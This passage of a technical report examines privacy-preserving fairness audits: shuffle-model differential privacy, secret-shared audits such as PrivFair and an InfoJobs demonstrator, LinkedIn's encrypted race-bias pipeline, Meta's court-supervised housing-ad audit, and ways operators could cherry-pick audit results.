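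The proof bounds this ratio by setting ε₂ to zero, where the ratio is smallest rather than largest. The appendix that Juarez and Korolova published with the 2023 version repeats the step. The correct value is:

ε = the larger of ε₂ and ε₁ + ln[2e^ε₂ ÷ (1 + e^ε₂)]

The second term can exceed ε₁ by up to ln 2, or about 0.69, so the variant is still private, but less so than the paper states. For ten million phones and an error of 0.01, the paper gives an ε of 1.86, but the correct value is about 2.41. The correction removes most of the variant's apparent advantage over Laplace noise.

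### Shuffling the reports

Local noise has to be large because the collector can see who sent each report. In the shuffle model, an intermediary called the shuffler removes that link. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Each device randomises its answer and encrypts it so that only the collector can read it. The shuffler puts the encrypted reports in random order and passes them on, so the collector can't tell who sent each one.

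Each report is then hidden among the others, so a device can add much less noise for the same overall protection. Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, quote a general bound for n people whose devices each use a local budget of L:

ε = ln[1 + 4(e^L − 1) × √(2 ln(4/δ)) ÷ √((e^L + 1) × n) + 4/n]

The bound applies only if L is at most ln[n ÷ (8 ln(2/δ)) − 1]. Otherwise the proven ε is simply L.

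The lender knows whom it approved, so a report can hide only among applicants with the same decision. For groups A and B, these are 4,430 approved applicants and 4,570 refused ones. With δ at one in a million, a local budget of 3.4 gives an overall ε of about 1. Each device then tells the truth 97% of the time:

| Where the noise goes, at an overall ε of 1 | Typical error in B's approvals | 95% interval for B's ratio |
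|---|---|---|
| Central | 2.8 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Shuffled | 13 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Local | 64 | 0.67 to 1.10 |

Shuffling recovers most of the lost accuracy, but B narrowly misses a pass because its 90% interval starts at 0.799. The advantage over the local model grows with the number of applicants, n. Cheu and colleagues show that the error in a shuffled count is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε, which does not depend on n. As n grows, each report is hidden among more people, so each device can send a false report less often and the total number of false reports stays about the same.

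A more sophisticated way of randomising would gain little. *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) shows that other methods can sometimes beat shuffled randomised response for a yes-or-no count, but that their relative advantage vanishes as δ approaches zero. The certified example has a δ of 0.46, which is far too large for meaningful privacy.

### Who still has to be trusted

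Shuffling protects people only if the shuffler and the collector don't work together. One safeguard is to pass the reports through a chain of servers that each reorder them, which Cheu and colleagues note is secure as long as one server is honest. Applicants can also weaken the protection by telling the collector what they sent, because each remaining report is then mixed with fewer reports the collector doesn't know. If 10% of the lender's approved applicants did this, the overall ε would rise only from 1.00 to 1.04. At 20%, the bound would no longer apply and the proven ε would rise to 3.4.

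Murakami and colleagues cite a case in which collusion by 10% of 600,000 users raises ε from 1 to 7.2. A jump that large probably means the proof stopped applying, not that the reports revealed so much more. The lender can avoid the problem by setting n to the number of applicants it is confident are honest.

Dishonest answers are a separate risk, which grows with the local noise because the correction for that noise magnifies them. In the local model at ε = 1, an approved applicant from A who always reports B adds about 1.6 people to B's estimated approvals. After the higher cut-off described earlier, 32 such applicants would be enough to make B's 350 approvals look like 400, and at ε = 0.1 only five would be needed.

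Murakami and colleagues address both problems by moving the noise from the devices to the shuffler, which discards some reports at random and adds dummy ones. The shuffler runs inside a trusted processor, a chip designed so that even the server's owner can't read the data. Such chips can still leak information through their patterns of memory use, and much of the paper is about preventing this. The method is designed for very large numbers of categories. An audit with three groups and two outcomes has only six counts, so a trusted processor could compute the table and add central noise. But the true labels would then leave people's devices, and their privacy would depend on the chip.

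## Running the audit across parties that may not share data

Secure computation can keep people's group labels hidden without the false answers that the local model requires. It hides the inputs so that nobody learns more than the agreed output, whereas differential privacy limits what that output reveals about any one person (Meisingseth and Rechberger, 2025, *SoK*).

A common technique is secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces. Suppose two parties want to count how many of three approved applicants belong to group B. A label is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the arithmetic starts again from 0 after 999:

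| Applicant | Label | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 |
| 2 | 0 | 204 | 796 |
| 3 | 1 | 958 | 43 |
| Total | 2 | 893 | 109 |

Each share alone is a random number that reveals nothing about the label. Each party adds up its own shares, and the two totals sum to 1,002, which wraps round to the correct count of 2. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers is slower than adding them because the parties have to exchange messages at every step.

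The count is exact, so the two-model attack described earlier works on it too. The parties can prevent this by adding noise inside the calculation, before anyone sees the result. This gives the accuracy of the central model without a trusted party. In the loan audit at ε = 1, the typical error in the count of B's approvals would be about 3 people, compared with 64 in the local model. PrivFair, LinkedIn's production system and a demonstrator at the job site InfoJobs all leave this step out.

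### Testing a model that its owner will not reveal

Suppose a bank wants to test a credit model on its customers before buying it. The seller won't reveal the model's parameters, and the bank won't hand over its customers' records. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents software for this situation. Both sides split their data into shares and send them to two or three servers. The servers apply the hidden model to the hidden records, count its right and wrong decisions for each group, and send shares of the results to the bank, which combines them.

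With two servers, the bank and the seller can each run one and don't have to trust anyone else. Three servers are faster, but the data stay secret only if no two of them work together. The software can also protect against servers that break the protocol instead of merely trying to learn from what they see, which takes longer still:

| Setting | Credit model with 47 parameters, 200 people | Image model with 1.5 million parameters, 56 images |
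|---|---|---|
| Three servers that follow the protocol | 1.4 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Three servers, one of which may cheat | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Two servers that follow the protocol | 3.3 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Two servers, one of which may cheat | 4 minutes | 11.9 hours |

Pentyala and colleagues expect the running time to grow in proportion to the amount of data. Checking a small credit model on the invented lender's 9,060 applications would then take between one minute and three hours, which is acceptable for a quarterly audit. Large models are much slower, taking about 13 minutes per image in the slowest setting.

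Nearly all of that time was spent running the hidden model. In the 11.9-hour audit, the fairness calculation took less than four minutes. The operator of a deployed model already has its decisions, so the parties could skip running the model and only count the decisions. The auditor would then have to trust the operator to supply its real decisions, a problem covered in a later section.

PrivFair's exact results also weaken its protection of the model. If the bank's test data include only one woman, the selection rate for women is the model's decision about her, so a bank that can repeat the audit with different data can query the model. Pentyala and colleagues warn that even letting outsiders query a model can leak its training data. The owner would need to limit the number of audits and require a minimum group size, or the servers would need to add noise.

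### Leaving the labels with a third party

PrivFair measures how a model treats the investigator's sample, but monitoring a deployed model requires group labels for the people it actually judged. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, designed with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. After the hiring decision, the applicant can state a characteristic such as ethnicity on a page run by an independent organisation. That organisation splits the answer into two shares, keeps one, sends the other to the platform and deletes the original. If the applicant declines, the organisation sends a share of a dummy value, so the platform can't tell who took part.

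The demonstrator processed 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes. InfoJobs played both roles and used age and gender data it already held. The test therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough, but it does not show whether two separate organisations can run it or whether enough applicants would answer.

The choice of third party may affect people's willingness to share data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, who trusted research centres more than commercial companies with their data. They ranked the type of data and the privacy protection as most important when asked directly, but gave more weight to the purpose of the audit and to payment when choosing between concrete scenarios.

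The InfoJobs dashboard shows exact figures for individual job offers and supports daily monitoring. Offers had 211 applications on average, and many would have far fewer answers about ethnicity. Suppose 10 of 50 respondents for one offer belong to a minority, and one more applicant receives a decision overnight. If the minority's proportion rises from 20% to 21.6%, the new applicant belongs to the minority. If it falls to 19.6%, the applicant doesn't, and if it stays at 20%, the applicant declined to answer. The platform would learn the applicant's response, which the secret shares and dummy values were meant to hide.

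### LinkedIn's system step by step

LinkedIn runs its audits between two of its own teams. The testing team holds race probabilities for US members, and the product team holds the outcomes of the model under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the June 2026 production version.

The testing team first prepares its table. For the roughly 6% of US members who have stated their race, it applies randomised response over six categories with ε = 4.5, which replaces 5.26% of the answers with false ones. For everyone else, it uses probabilities from BISG. It then lowers any probability above 0.825 to just below that level and spreads the difference over the other categories. This clipping changes only the most confident BISG estimates, about a tenth of them, but it changes every self-report, which would otherwise stand out with a probability of 1.

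The two teams then follow these steps:

1. The testing team encrypts its member IDs with one key and the race probabilities with another. It sends the table to the product team and deletes the original.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and outcomes and sends them to the testing team.
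4. The testing team adds its own encryption to these IDs, matches the two tables and deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the encrypted outcomes.
6. The product team decrypts the sums and divides them to get a figure for each group.

The matching in step 4 works because the order of encryption does not matter. In simplified form, encrypting an ID x means raising it to a secret power, and (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a. A member who appears in both tables therefore has the same doubly encrypted ID in each.

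Step 5 relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. LinkedIn's version can add two encrypted numbers or multiply one by a known number. These two operations are enough to compute a weighted sum, because the testing team knows the weights. The product team does any sorting or comparing before it encrypts its data.

Division is impossible under this encryption, so the testing team sends the product team each fraction's numerator and denominator separately. It multiplies both by the same random whole number to hide their true values. Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 0.68, 0.11 and 0.90 of belonging to B, and the lender approved the first two. After the probabilities are multiplied by 100 to make them whole numbers, they sum to 79 for the approved applicants and 169 for all three. If the random number is 500, the product team sees 39,500 and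 84,500 and divides them to get the correct rate of 0.467.

This masking usually fails to conceal the original sums, although Osoba and colleagues state that it does. The largest number that divides both 39,500 and 84,500 is 500, and dividing by it gives back 79 and 169. This method recovers the sums exactly when they have no common factor above 1, which is true of about 61% of pairs of large random whole numbers. Otherwise the common factor is usually small, which leaves only a few possibilities for the sums. The testing team could avoid the problem by dividing each probability by the group's total before step 5, since it knows all the probabilities in the matched table. The product team would then see only the final rate.

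To measure sampling error, the testing team draws 1,000 samples with replacement from the matched table and repeats the weighted sums for each. The product team decrypts all 1,000 results for every group, and the middle 95% of each group's results form its confidence interval. Resampling multiplies the work by 1,000, but the computers can process the samples in parallel. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version without resampling, which matched two tables of 20 million records in under an hour. Debugging was a greater burden than computation, and Osoba and colleagues report that testing the two-party system took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable single-party one.

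### What the encryption and noise protect

LinkedIn adds noise only to self-reported labels, so the results are computed exactly from the outcomes and the prepared probabilities. A product team that wanted to know one member's race could enter an outcome of 1 for that member and 0 for everyone else. Each group's result would then be the member's probability of belonging to the group, divided by the group's total. With the lender's groups, an applicant who is 68% likely to be in B would produce 0.68 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00068 for B. The team could then multiply by the approximate group size to recover the 68%.

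The attack needs only one measurement, and requiring a minimum number of records doesn't prevent it. LinkedIn relies on the governance rules described earlier to stop such misuse, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues also mention a ban on repeating a measurement with only a few records changed. But because encryption hides the outcomes from the testing team, that team couldn't tell if a product team had broken the rules.

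If a member never stated their race, the attacker learns only the BISG estimate from the result, which anyone with the member's surname and postcode could calculate from public tables. If the member did state it, the attacker learns a label that is false 5.26% of the time. As shown earlier, an ε of 4.5 can take an attacker from 50% to 99% sure.

Osoba and colleagues say the randomised response is mainly meant to protect these members when LinkedIn repeats its measurements, but that is when its protection appears weakest. LinkedIn deletes the randomised labels after each run, and the published design doesn't mention reusing the same false answers, so each run presumably randomises the true labels again. Two runs would then have a combined ε of 9, and ten runs an ε of 45. Keeping one set of randomised labels would hold the total at 4.5, but it would mean storing a table of false race data,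 which LinkedIn rejected.

The testing team could also learn many of the members in the product team's data, which the shuffling in step 2 is meant to prevent. A BISG estimate is calculated directly from a surname and a postcode, and few members share both. If the testing team recalculated the estimates, it could recognise many of the rows it decrypts in step 5, although the outcomes would remain encrypted.

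The system separates two teams within LinkedIn, which protects members against a curious employee or a stolen file. It offers little protection against LinkedIn itself, because the company holds the names, self-reports and outcomes and runs both teams' software.

Private matching has similar problems in other settings. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023) show in *AnonPSI* that someone can work out who is in the other party's data by repeating the match with different lists and looking at the exact number of matches each time. They recommend combining private matching with other protections. The working paper *DP-PSI* (2022) had already proposed combining it with differential privacy.

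LinkedIn could add noise to its output by having the testing team encrypt a random number and add it to each weighted sum before sending the sum. The product team would see only the noisy result, and the testing team, which knows the noise, would not see the result. At ε = 1, the noise would typically change the selection rate of a group of 10,000 by about 0.02 percentage points. LinkedIn would also have to replace the 1,000 resamples with a formula for the interval, because every resample would use more of the privacy budget. The formula would require squaring numbers, which LinkedIn's encryption can't do, but the product team could square its outcomes before encrypting them.

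### Validation and production results

Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on 40,000 synthetic search queries, each with ten ranked results. They used LinkedIn's most complicated measure, the listwise outcome test, which compares how relevant neighbouring results in a ranking turned out to be. The encrypted results matched the known answers to within 0.0003.

The test is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but its race probabilities were random and unrelated to the outcomes, so the correct answer was the same for every pair of groups. Attaching the probabilities to the wrong people would have produced the same results. A stronger test would include a known disparity between groups and check that the system finds it.

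The labels introduce further errors. Badrinarayanan and colleagues left it to future work to correct for the false answers, and the formulas for the production version still don't do so. The effect is greatest for small groups. If 1% of respondents belong to a group, just over half of the labels naming that group will be false. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose BISG probabilities are spread over several groups also pull the groups' figures closer together. The confidence intervals don't account for errors in BISG.

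LinkedIn has published two production measurements and rated both "low bias". The first applied the listwise outcome test to a system that ranks members. The testing team merged the six categories into two, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other. This gave each comparison more data, but it could hide a disparity that affects only one of the merged groups. Where two adjacent members in the top six ranks came from different groups, the test found no significant case in which the lower-ranked member was more relevant on average.

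The test can miss a moderate bias even with perfect labels. Suppose each result is normally 0.05 more relevant than the next, but the model underrates one group by 0.03. When a member of that group is just below someone from the other group, the gap shrinks to 0.02. When they are just above, the gap grows to 0.08. Neither gap is negative, so the model passes. Comparing the two gaps would reveal the bias.

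The second measurement compared how well a recommendation system ranks items for viewers in each of the six groups. The quality score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order. The groups' 96% confidence intervals all overlapped, which is weak evidence of equal treatment, as explained earlier. Osoba and colleagues give neither the scores nor the widths of the intervals, so readers can't tell how large a disparity the test could have missed.

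Every group also scored below 80% of the figure for the full test data. Under LinkedIn's own definition of this measure, a group fails if it scores too far below the overall figure, so all six groups would have failed with any tolerance below 20% of that figure. LinkedIn instead based its verdict on the overlapping intervals.

Osoba and colleagues think the scores are low most likely because the test excluded some members. BISG works only for the US, and some states' privacy laws ruled out their residents too. This is plausible, but an error in matching or calculation could also produce low scores, and they don't report checking which it was. The product team could check without any race data by calculating the quality score for the included members alone. If the explanation is correct, the included members receive rankings that score more than a fifth below the overall figure, which would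 be worth investigating.

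## Meta's court-supervised audit of housing ads

LinkedIn audits itself voluntarily and decides what to publish. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to meet numerical targets under a court judgment, and an outside firm checked its figures. The firm also tested how much the noise added for privacy changed the score that determined compliance.

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, after the federal housing department investigated the company. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it. The Justice Department alleged that the people who saw housing ads differed by sex and race from those eligible to see them. Meta settled at once, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that the company denied any wrongdoing.

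Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the delivery of housing ads so that the people who see each ad more closely resemble those eligible to see it.

In January 2023, the court adopted the targets the two sides had negotiated. Meta then had to report its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta had proposed and the department accepted.

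### Variance and coverage

The settlement gives each ad a score called its variance, which is unrelated to the statistical variance of earlier sections. It compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one display of the ad:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

For an invented ad, the calculation by race could look like this:

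| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| African American | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Other | 13% | 12% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 12 points, so the variance is 6%. Meta would have to move 6% of the ad's impressions to other groups to match the eligible audience exactly.

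Coverage is the percentage of ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The settlement uses thresholds of 5% and 10%, for sex and for race, and sets separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000. These eight targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed the same. Meta met all of them in each of the five periods that Guidehouse reviewed. These are the results for race among ads with at least 300 impressions:

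| Period | Target at 10% | Result at 10% | Target at 5% | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| May–August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| September–December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| January–April 2024 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 56.8% | 59.5% |
| May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Coverage for sex was higher throughout, reaching 93.7% at the 10% threshold in the last period.

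An ad can have low variance and still greatly under-deliver to a small group. Suppose the invented ad's delivery matched the eligible audience, except that 5% of all its impressions went to white users instead of African American users. African American users would receive 7% of impressions instead of 12%, and white users 65% instead of 60%. The impact ratio would be (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (65 ÷ 60), or 0.54, far below four-fifths, yet the ad would count as a success even at the stricter threshold. The final targets also allow about a fifth of ads to exceed 10% variance for race by any amount.

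### Where the noise enters

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race with BISG and assigns each user to a group if the probability that they belong to it exceeds 50%. It then counts the impressions for each group in the eligible audience and among the people who saw the ad, and adds noise to these counts. If the noise makes a group's count of actual impressions negative, Meta sets it to zero. Meta calculates variance and coverage for race from the noisy counts.

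The agreement on the targets also sets the amount of noise. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with this title, refers to that agreement but does not give ε, so readers can't tell how well the noise protects anyone. One person can be eligible for many ads on the same day, and each ad's counts would add to that person's total ε. Guidehouse's task was to verify the compliance figures, not the privacy protection.

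### The first verification

For the first period, Guidehouse recalculated every figure from Meta's totals for each ad and got the same results. This shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but those totals already contained noise. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it could not repeat the earlier steps on real ads.

Instead, it created synthetic data. It drew about 10,000 surnames and postcodes from the 2010 census, paired them to make invented people, and assigned these people to invented ads. Meta processed the data 30 times with fresh noise, and Guidehouse processed them without noise:

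| Measure | Without noise | With noise, average of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Lowest variance of any ad | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Highest variance of any ad | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Coverage at 5% | 54.2% | 32.9% |
| Coverage at 10% | 96.0% | 85.3% |

Coverage at 5% fell by 21 points, about six times the 3.6-point margin by which Meta had passed that test on real ads. The drop was large partly because nearly a third of the synthetic ads had a true variance within one point of the threshold, where a little noise can change the result.

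The measured variance of a single ad was almost meaningless. For one ad, it ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over the 30 runs on the same data. Coverage varied much less, from 30.1% to 35.0%, because random errors in individual ads partly cancel. But averaging over many ads doesn't remove the upward bias in each ad's variance, so coverage was consistently too low.

Noise may not explain the whole difference. Meta's average counts for the four racial groups differed from Guidehouse's by 17 to 22 people each, but the totals differed by only 0.3. Independent noise large enough to shift the groups this much would almost certainly have shifted the total by more. Small differences in how Meta and Guidehouse assigned race are a likelier cause. Guidehouse reported a similar pattern in October 2023, which Meta attributed partly to differences in preparing the census data. A net of only about 40 people in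 10,000 changed groups, so noise probably still caused most of the drop.

### Whether the noise counts against Meta

Meta argued, using mathematics and an experiment, that noise lowers coverage. If it does, a company that passes with noise would also have passed without it.

Mathematically, noise should raise variance most when the two distributions are close together, because random errors in either direction add to a distance that is near zero. When the true difference is large, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

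Suppose the invented ad above had 300 impressions and typical noise of 10 impressions in each group's count. If its audience matched the eligible audience exactly, its measured variance would still average about 5%. If its true variance were 12%, its measured variance would average about 12.5%. Guidehouse's synthetic results fit this pattern, since noise raised the lowest variance much more than the highest.

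Meta ran the experiment on the synthetic data and a sample of its real ads. It added noise once and treated the result as the truth, then added noise again and measured the change. Over 100 repetitions, the second round raised variance and lowered coverage on average.

This is reasonable evidence that noise raises average variance. The second round probably understates the effect, because the first has already raised the low values, which noise affects most. The experiment is weaker evidence about coverage. Suppose 100 ads all have a true variance of 5.5%, so none meets the 5% threshold, and noise typically shifts each by one point in either direction. Ignoring the upward bias, 31 would appear to meet the threshold after the first round and 36 after the second. The experiment would show a gain of five ads, although the two rounds of noise had together added 36.

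Guidehouse identified this exception in October 2023. Noise moves ads across the threshold in both directions, so its effect on coverage depends on how many ads are on each side. If 100 ads are just below 5% and 60 are just above, and noise moves a quarter of each group across, coverage loses 25 ads and gains 15. If the numbers are reversed, coverage gains 10 ads overall.

Guidehouse checked the distribution of Meta's real ads and found more of them just below each threshold than just above it, so it concluded that noise would not raise coverage. This is plausible, but the distribution came from noisy counts, and the noise could have smoothed out a cluster of ads just above the threshold.

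Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) includes a second exception. Setting negative counts to zero can make an ad look fairer than it was. Suppose an ad had 300 impressions and none went to African American users, who were 12% of the eligible audience. With typical noise of 10, the noisy count would be negative half the time and would then be set to zero. The resulting count would average about four, so the group would appear to have received about 1.3% of the impressions. Ads that exclude a group completely therefore benefit most from this rule.

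Guidehouse accepted the rule because a real count of impressions can't be negative and other users of differential privacy also use it. But Meta could remove this source of bias, with no loss of privacy, by calculating variance before setting the negative counts to zero for display.

The measured effect of noise became much smaller in later reports:

| Report | Average variance, without and with noise | Coverage at 5%, without and with noise | Widest range for one ad |
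|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5.0%, 6.7% | 54.2%, 32.9% | 2.9% to 26.3% |
| October 2023 | 6.1%, 6.2% | 39.2%, 36.6% | 7.4% to 9.4% |
| March 2024 | 5.6%, 5.6% | 61.6%, 60.3% | 1.6% to 10.8% |
| October 2024 | 6.4%, 6.4% | 53.5%, 54.1% | 3.1% to 14.1% |

This is probably because Guidehouse made its synthetic population much larger, so the same amount of noise had less effect. The October 2023 data contained a million people, and noise lowered coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, even though 44% of the ads were within one percentage point of the 5% threshold.

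The later tests are also a better guide to Meta's real ads. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) explains that Guidehouse now chose each synthetic ad's number of impressions and variance to resemble figures Meta had reported. Noise therefore probably changes Meta's coverage by about a point, not 21. In the October 2024 test, noise raised coverage by 0.6 points at both thresholds, contrary to Meta's general claim. But it almost certainly did not change the verdict, because Meta had exceeded its targets for that period by 3.7 and 7.2 points.

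The two sides negotiated the targets knowing that Meta would add noise, and figures such as 69.7% appear to come from measurements. If those measurements included noise, the targets already allowed for it, and Meta should get no further credit for passing despite the noise.

### Errors from race estimates and sampling

Two other choices sometimes affected the score as much as the noise did. One was the 50% threshold for assigning race. Guidehouse repeated its calculations with 60%, which is also common in finance, and compared the results with Meta's noisy ones. That comparison mixes two effects. Comparing Guidehouse's own noise-free results shows the effect of the threshold alone:

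| Report | Coverage at 5%, with race thresholds of 50% and 60% | Coverage at 10%, with race thresholds of 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 54.2%, 12.9% | 96.0%, 59.5% |
| March 2024 | 61.6%, 62.3% | 84.2%, 84.6% |
| October 2024 | 53.5%, 52.2% | 78.1%, 80.5% |

In the first test, the threshold mattered about twice as much as the noise at 5%. In the more realistic later tests, the threshold raised or lowered coverage by at most 2.5 points. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because other organisations use it.

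None of these tests shows whether the estimates of race are correct. The synthetic people had surnames and postcodes but no self-reported race, so Guidehouse could only confirm that its BISG estimates agreed with Meta's. In the mortgage data described earlier, assigning race by threshold exaggerated disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Meta would need a sample of users with self-reported race to find out whether thresholding exaggerates or hides disparities in ad delivery.

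The other choice was to measure the eligible audience from a sample of users. In its October 2023 tests, Guidehouse found that Meta's samples of up to 5,000 people raised coverage at 5% from 39.2% to 43.6%. This error favoured Meta and was larger than the effect of noise in the same report. Meta passed by 5.0 points in that period, so an error of this size would have accounted for most of the margin but would not have changed the result. In the two later reports in the table above, sampling lowered coverage by 3.0 and 0.6 points.

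Guidehouse's questions about sampling also led Meta to discover a fault in its sampling software, which was supposed to request 6,000 users and return at least 75% of them. In late 2023, about one sample in ten fell short without triggering an alarm. Guidehouse treated a sample as adequate if it had at least 385 people, because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This is a poor standard for a test with a 5% threshold, because with 385 people and the groups in the invented ad, sampling error alone would produce an average variance of about 3%. But such errors would usually count against Meta, and over 99.7% of samples had at least 385 people. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

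### Ads too small to measure

The targets cover only ads with at least 300 impressions. Noise makes smaller ads the hardest to measure, but a landlord with one flat to let may well place such an ad, and the targets do not measure how fairly Meta delivers it.

Meta also leaves out some impressions from larger ads. It does not estimate race for users whose postcode area is unknown or has fewer than 100 adults, or for ad audiences of fewer than ten people. To limit the loss, it carries small daily groups over to the next day.

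Guidehouse checked whether these gaps could have changed the verdict by comparing the impressions counted by sex with those counted by race. In the October 2024 report, the two counts of actual impressions differed by more than 20% for 1.67% of ads. As a worst case, Guidehouse treated all of those ads as having failed. Race coverage at 10% fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. This is a good way to handle missing data because the conclusion doesn't depend on guessing what the data would have shown.

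The rules also limited the 2023 figures to ads that began and ended within one four-month period, which excluded most long-running campaigns. In early 2024, Meta omitted some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. Guidehouse added them back in its June 2024 report, and Meta still met every target.

### What Meta could do and still pass

Variance compares shares, so Meta can lower it without showing an ad to anyone new. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) calls this "leveling down". Suppose men and women each make up half of an ad's eligible audience, and Meta shows the ad 600 times to men and 400 times to women. The variance is 10%. Meta could reduce it to zero by showing the ad 200 more times to women. It could also do so by showing the ad 200 fewer times to men, which wouldn't help any woman find a home.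 An auditor could reveal this by publishing the number of people reached in each group alongside the variance.

Counting impressions instead of people creates a similar problem. If 400 men each see an ad once and 40 women each see it ten times, both groups have 400 impressions and the variance is zero, even though ten times as many men have seen the ad.

The definition of the eligible audience can hide a disparity that affects all housing ads. According to Guidehouse, each eligible user counts in proportion to the number of housing ads Meta showed them in the previous 30 days. This makes some sense, because Meta can't show many ads to someone who rarely opens the app. But it also means that if Meta has been showing a group fewer housing ads, that group counts for less in the benchmark.

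An ad might have 800 white and 200 African American users in its eligible audience. If Meta had shown each white user ten housing ads in the past month and each African American user five, the weighted totals would be 8,000 and 1,000. African American users would make up 11% of the benchmark instead of 20%. Meta could then give them 11% of the new ad's impressions, preserving the existing disparity, and still score a variance of zero. Weighting people by how often they use the platform, or by all the ads they see, would reduce this problem.

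Meta's results are therefore good evidence that the system met its agreed targets, but weaker evidence that more people in disadvantaged groups saw housing ads.

### After June 2026

The Justice Department and Meta told the court in a joint letter that the settlement's term would end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended the term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system for housing ads or report its results.

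The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The last covers the period to August 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December. The five reports cover fewer than 20 of the roughly 41 months from the start of the first reporting period to the end of the term, although Meta had to report throughout.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) announced plans to extend it, and the company later applied it voluntarily to job and credit ads. The settlement's targets and outside reviews never covered those ads. If the system is still running, Meta can now change the noise, the race threshold or the targets without the department's agreement.

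## Checking that the operator ran the audit honestly

Guidehouse could confirm that Meta's results followed from its totals, but it had to trust the totals. An auditor who receives only a noisy table from the lender is in the same position. With the higher cut-off described earlier, B's impact ratio is 0.78. The lender could hide this by auditing last quarter's model, which had a ratio of 0.86, while using the new one. It could instead leave 28 refused applicants from B out of the data, which would raise the ratio to 0.80.

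The lender could also choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. At ε = 0.1, adding 30 to B's approvals and subtracting 30 from its refusals raises the ratio to 0.84. The result would look normal, because randomly drawn noise at this ε moves a count by more than 30 people 22% of the time. The lender could also justify keeping the noise secret, since anyone who knew it could recover the exact counts. At ε = 1, shifts of three people would look just as normal, but they would barely change B's ratio.

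### Rerunning the audit until it passes

A lender that can run the audit in private can cheat without falsifying anything, by rerunning it with correctly generated noise and publishing only the result it likes. Suppose the auditor passes any noisy ratio of at least 0.80. At ε = 0.1, the new model would pass 28% of the time, so five runs would give it an 80% chance of at least one pass. The three-outcome rule is harder to beat because the whole 90% interval has to lie above 0.80. A single run would pass only about 1.3% of the time, but 50 runs would give the lender a roughly even chance of at least one pass.

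Reruns also weaken privacy. Anyone who sees all 50 results could learn as much as a total ε of 5 allows, instead of 0.1. The guarantee is weaker even if the lender shows people only the result that passed and never reveals how many runs it took. Repeating the audit until it passes changes the probability of each passing result:

Pr(published result) = Pr(that result in one run) ÷ Pr(one run passes)

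Changing one applicant's record can raise the first probability by a factor of e^ε and lower the second by the same factor, so the published result satisfies differential privacy only at 2ε.

An operator can also redraw the sample of records that an auditor inspects. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, consider a dataset of 1,000 records, 10 of them bad, from which the auditor sees a random sample of 100. The sample contains no bad records 35% of the time. If the operator can secretly draw five samples and show the one with the fewest bad records, the chance that the auditor sees none rises to 88%.

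Their protocol, NoCherry, prevents this by fixing the data before anyone knows the sample:

1. The operator makes a cryptographic fingerprint of every record and registers the list with several independent servers.
2. Seconds later, a public network that no single party controls produces a random number, which determines the sample.
3. Each server accepts only one list under a name agreed in advance, such as "loans, third quarter". The auditor asks the servers what the operator registered, so abandoning an unwelcome draw counts as a failure.

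Preparing the list for 100,000 records takes 0.2 seconds. Under the rule, even a genuine fault at one server makes the audit fail. The protocol proves that the sample was drawn fairly from the registered list, but not that the list was complete.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

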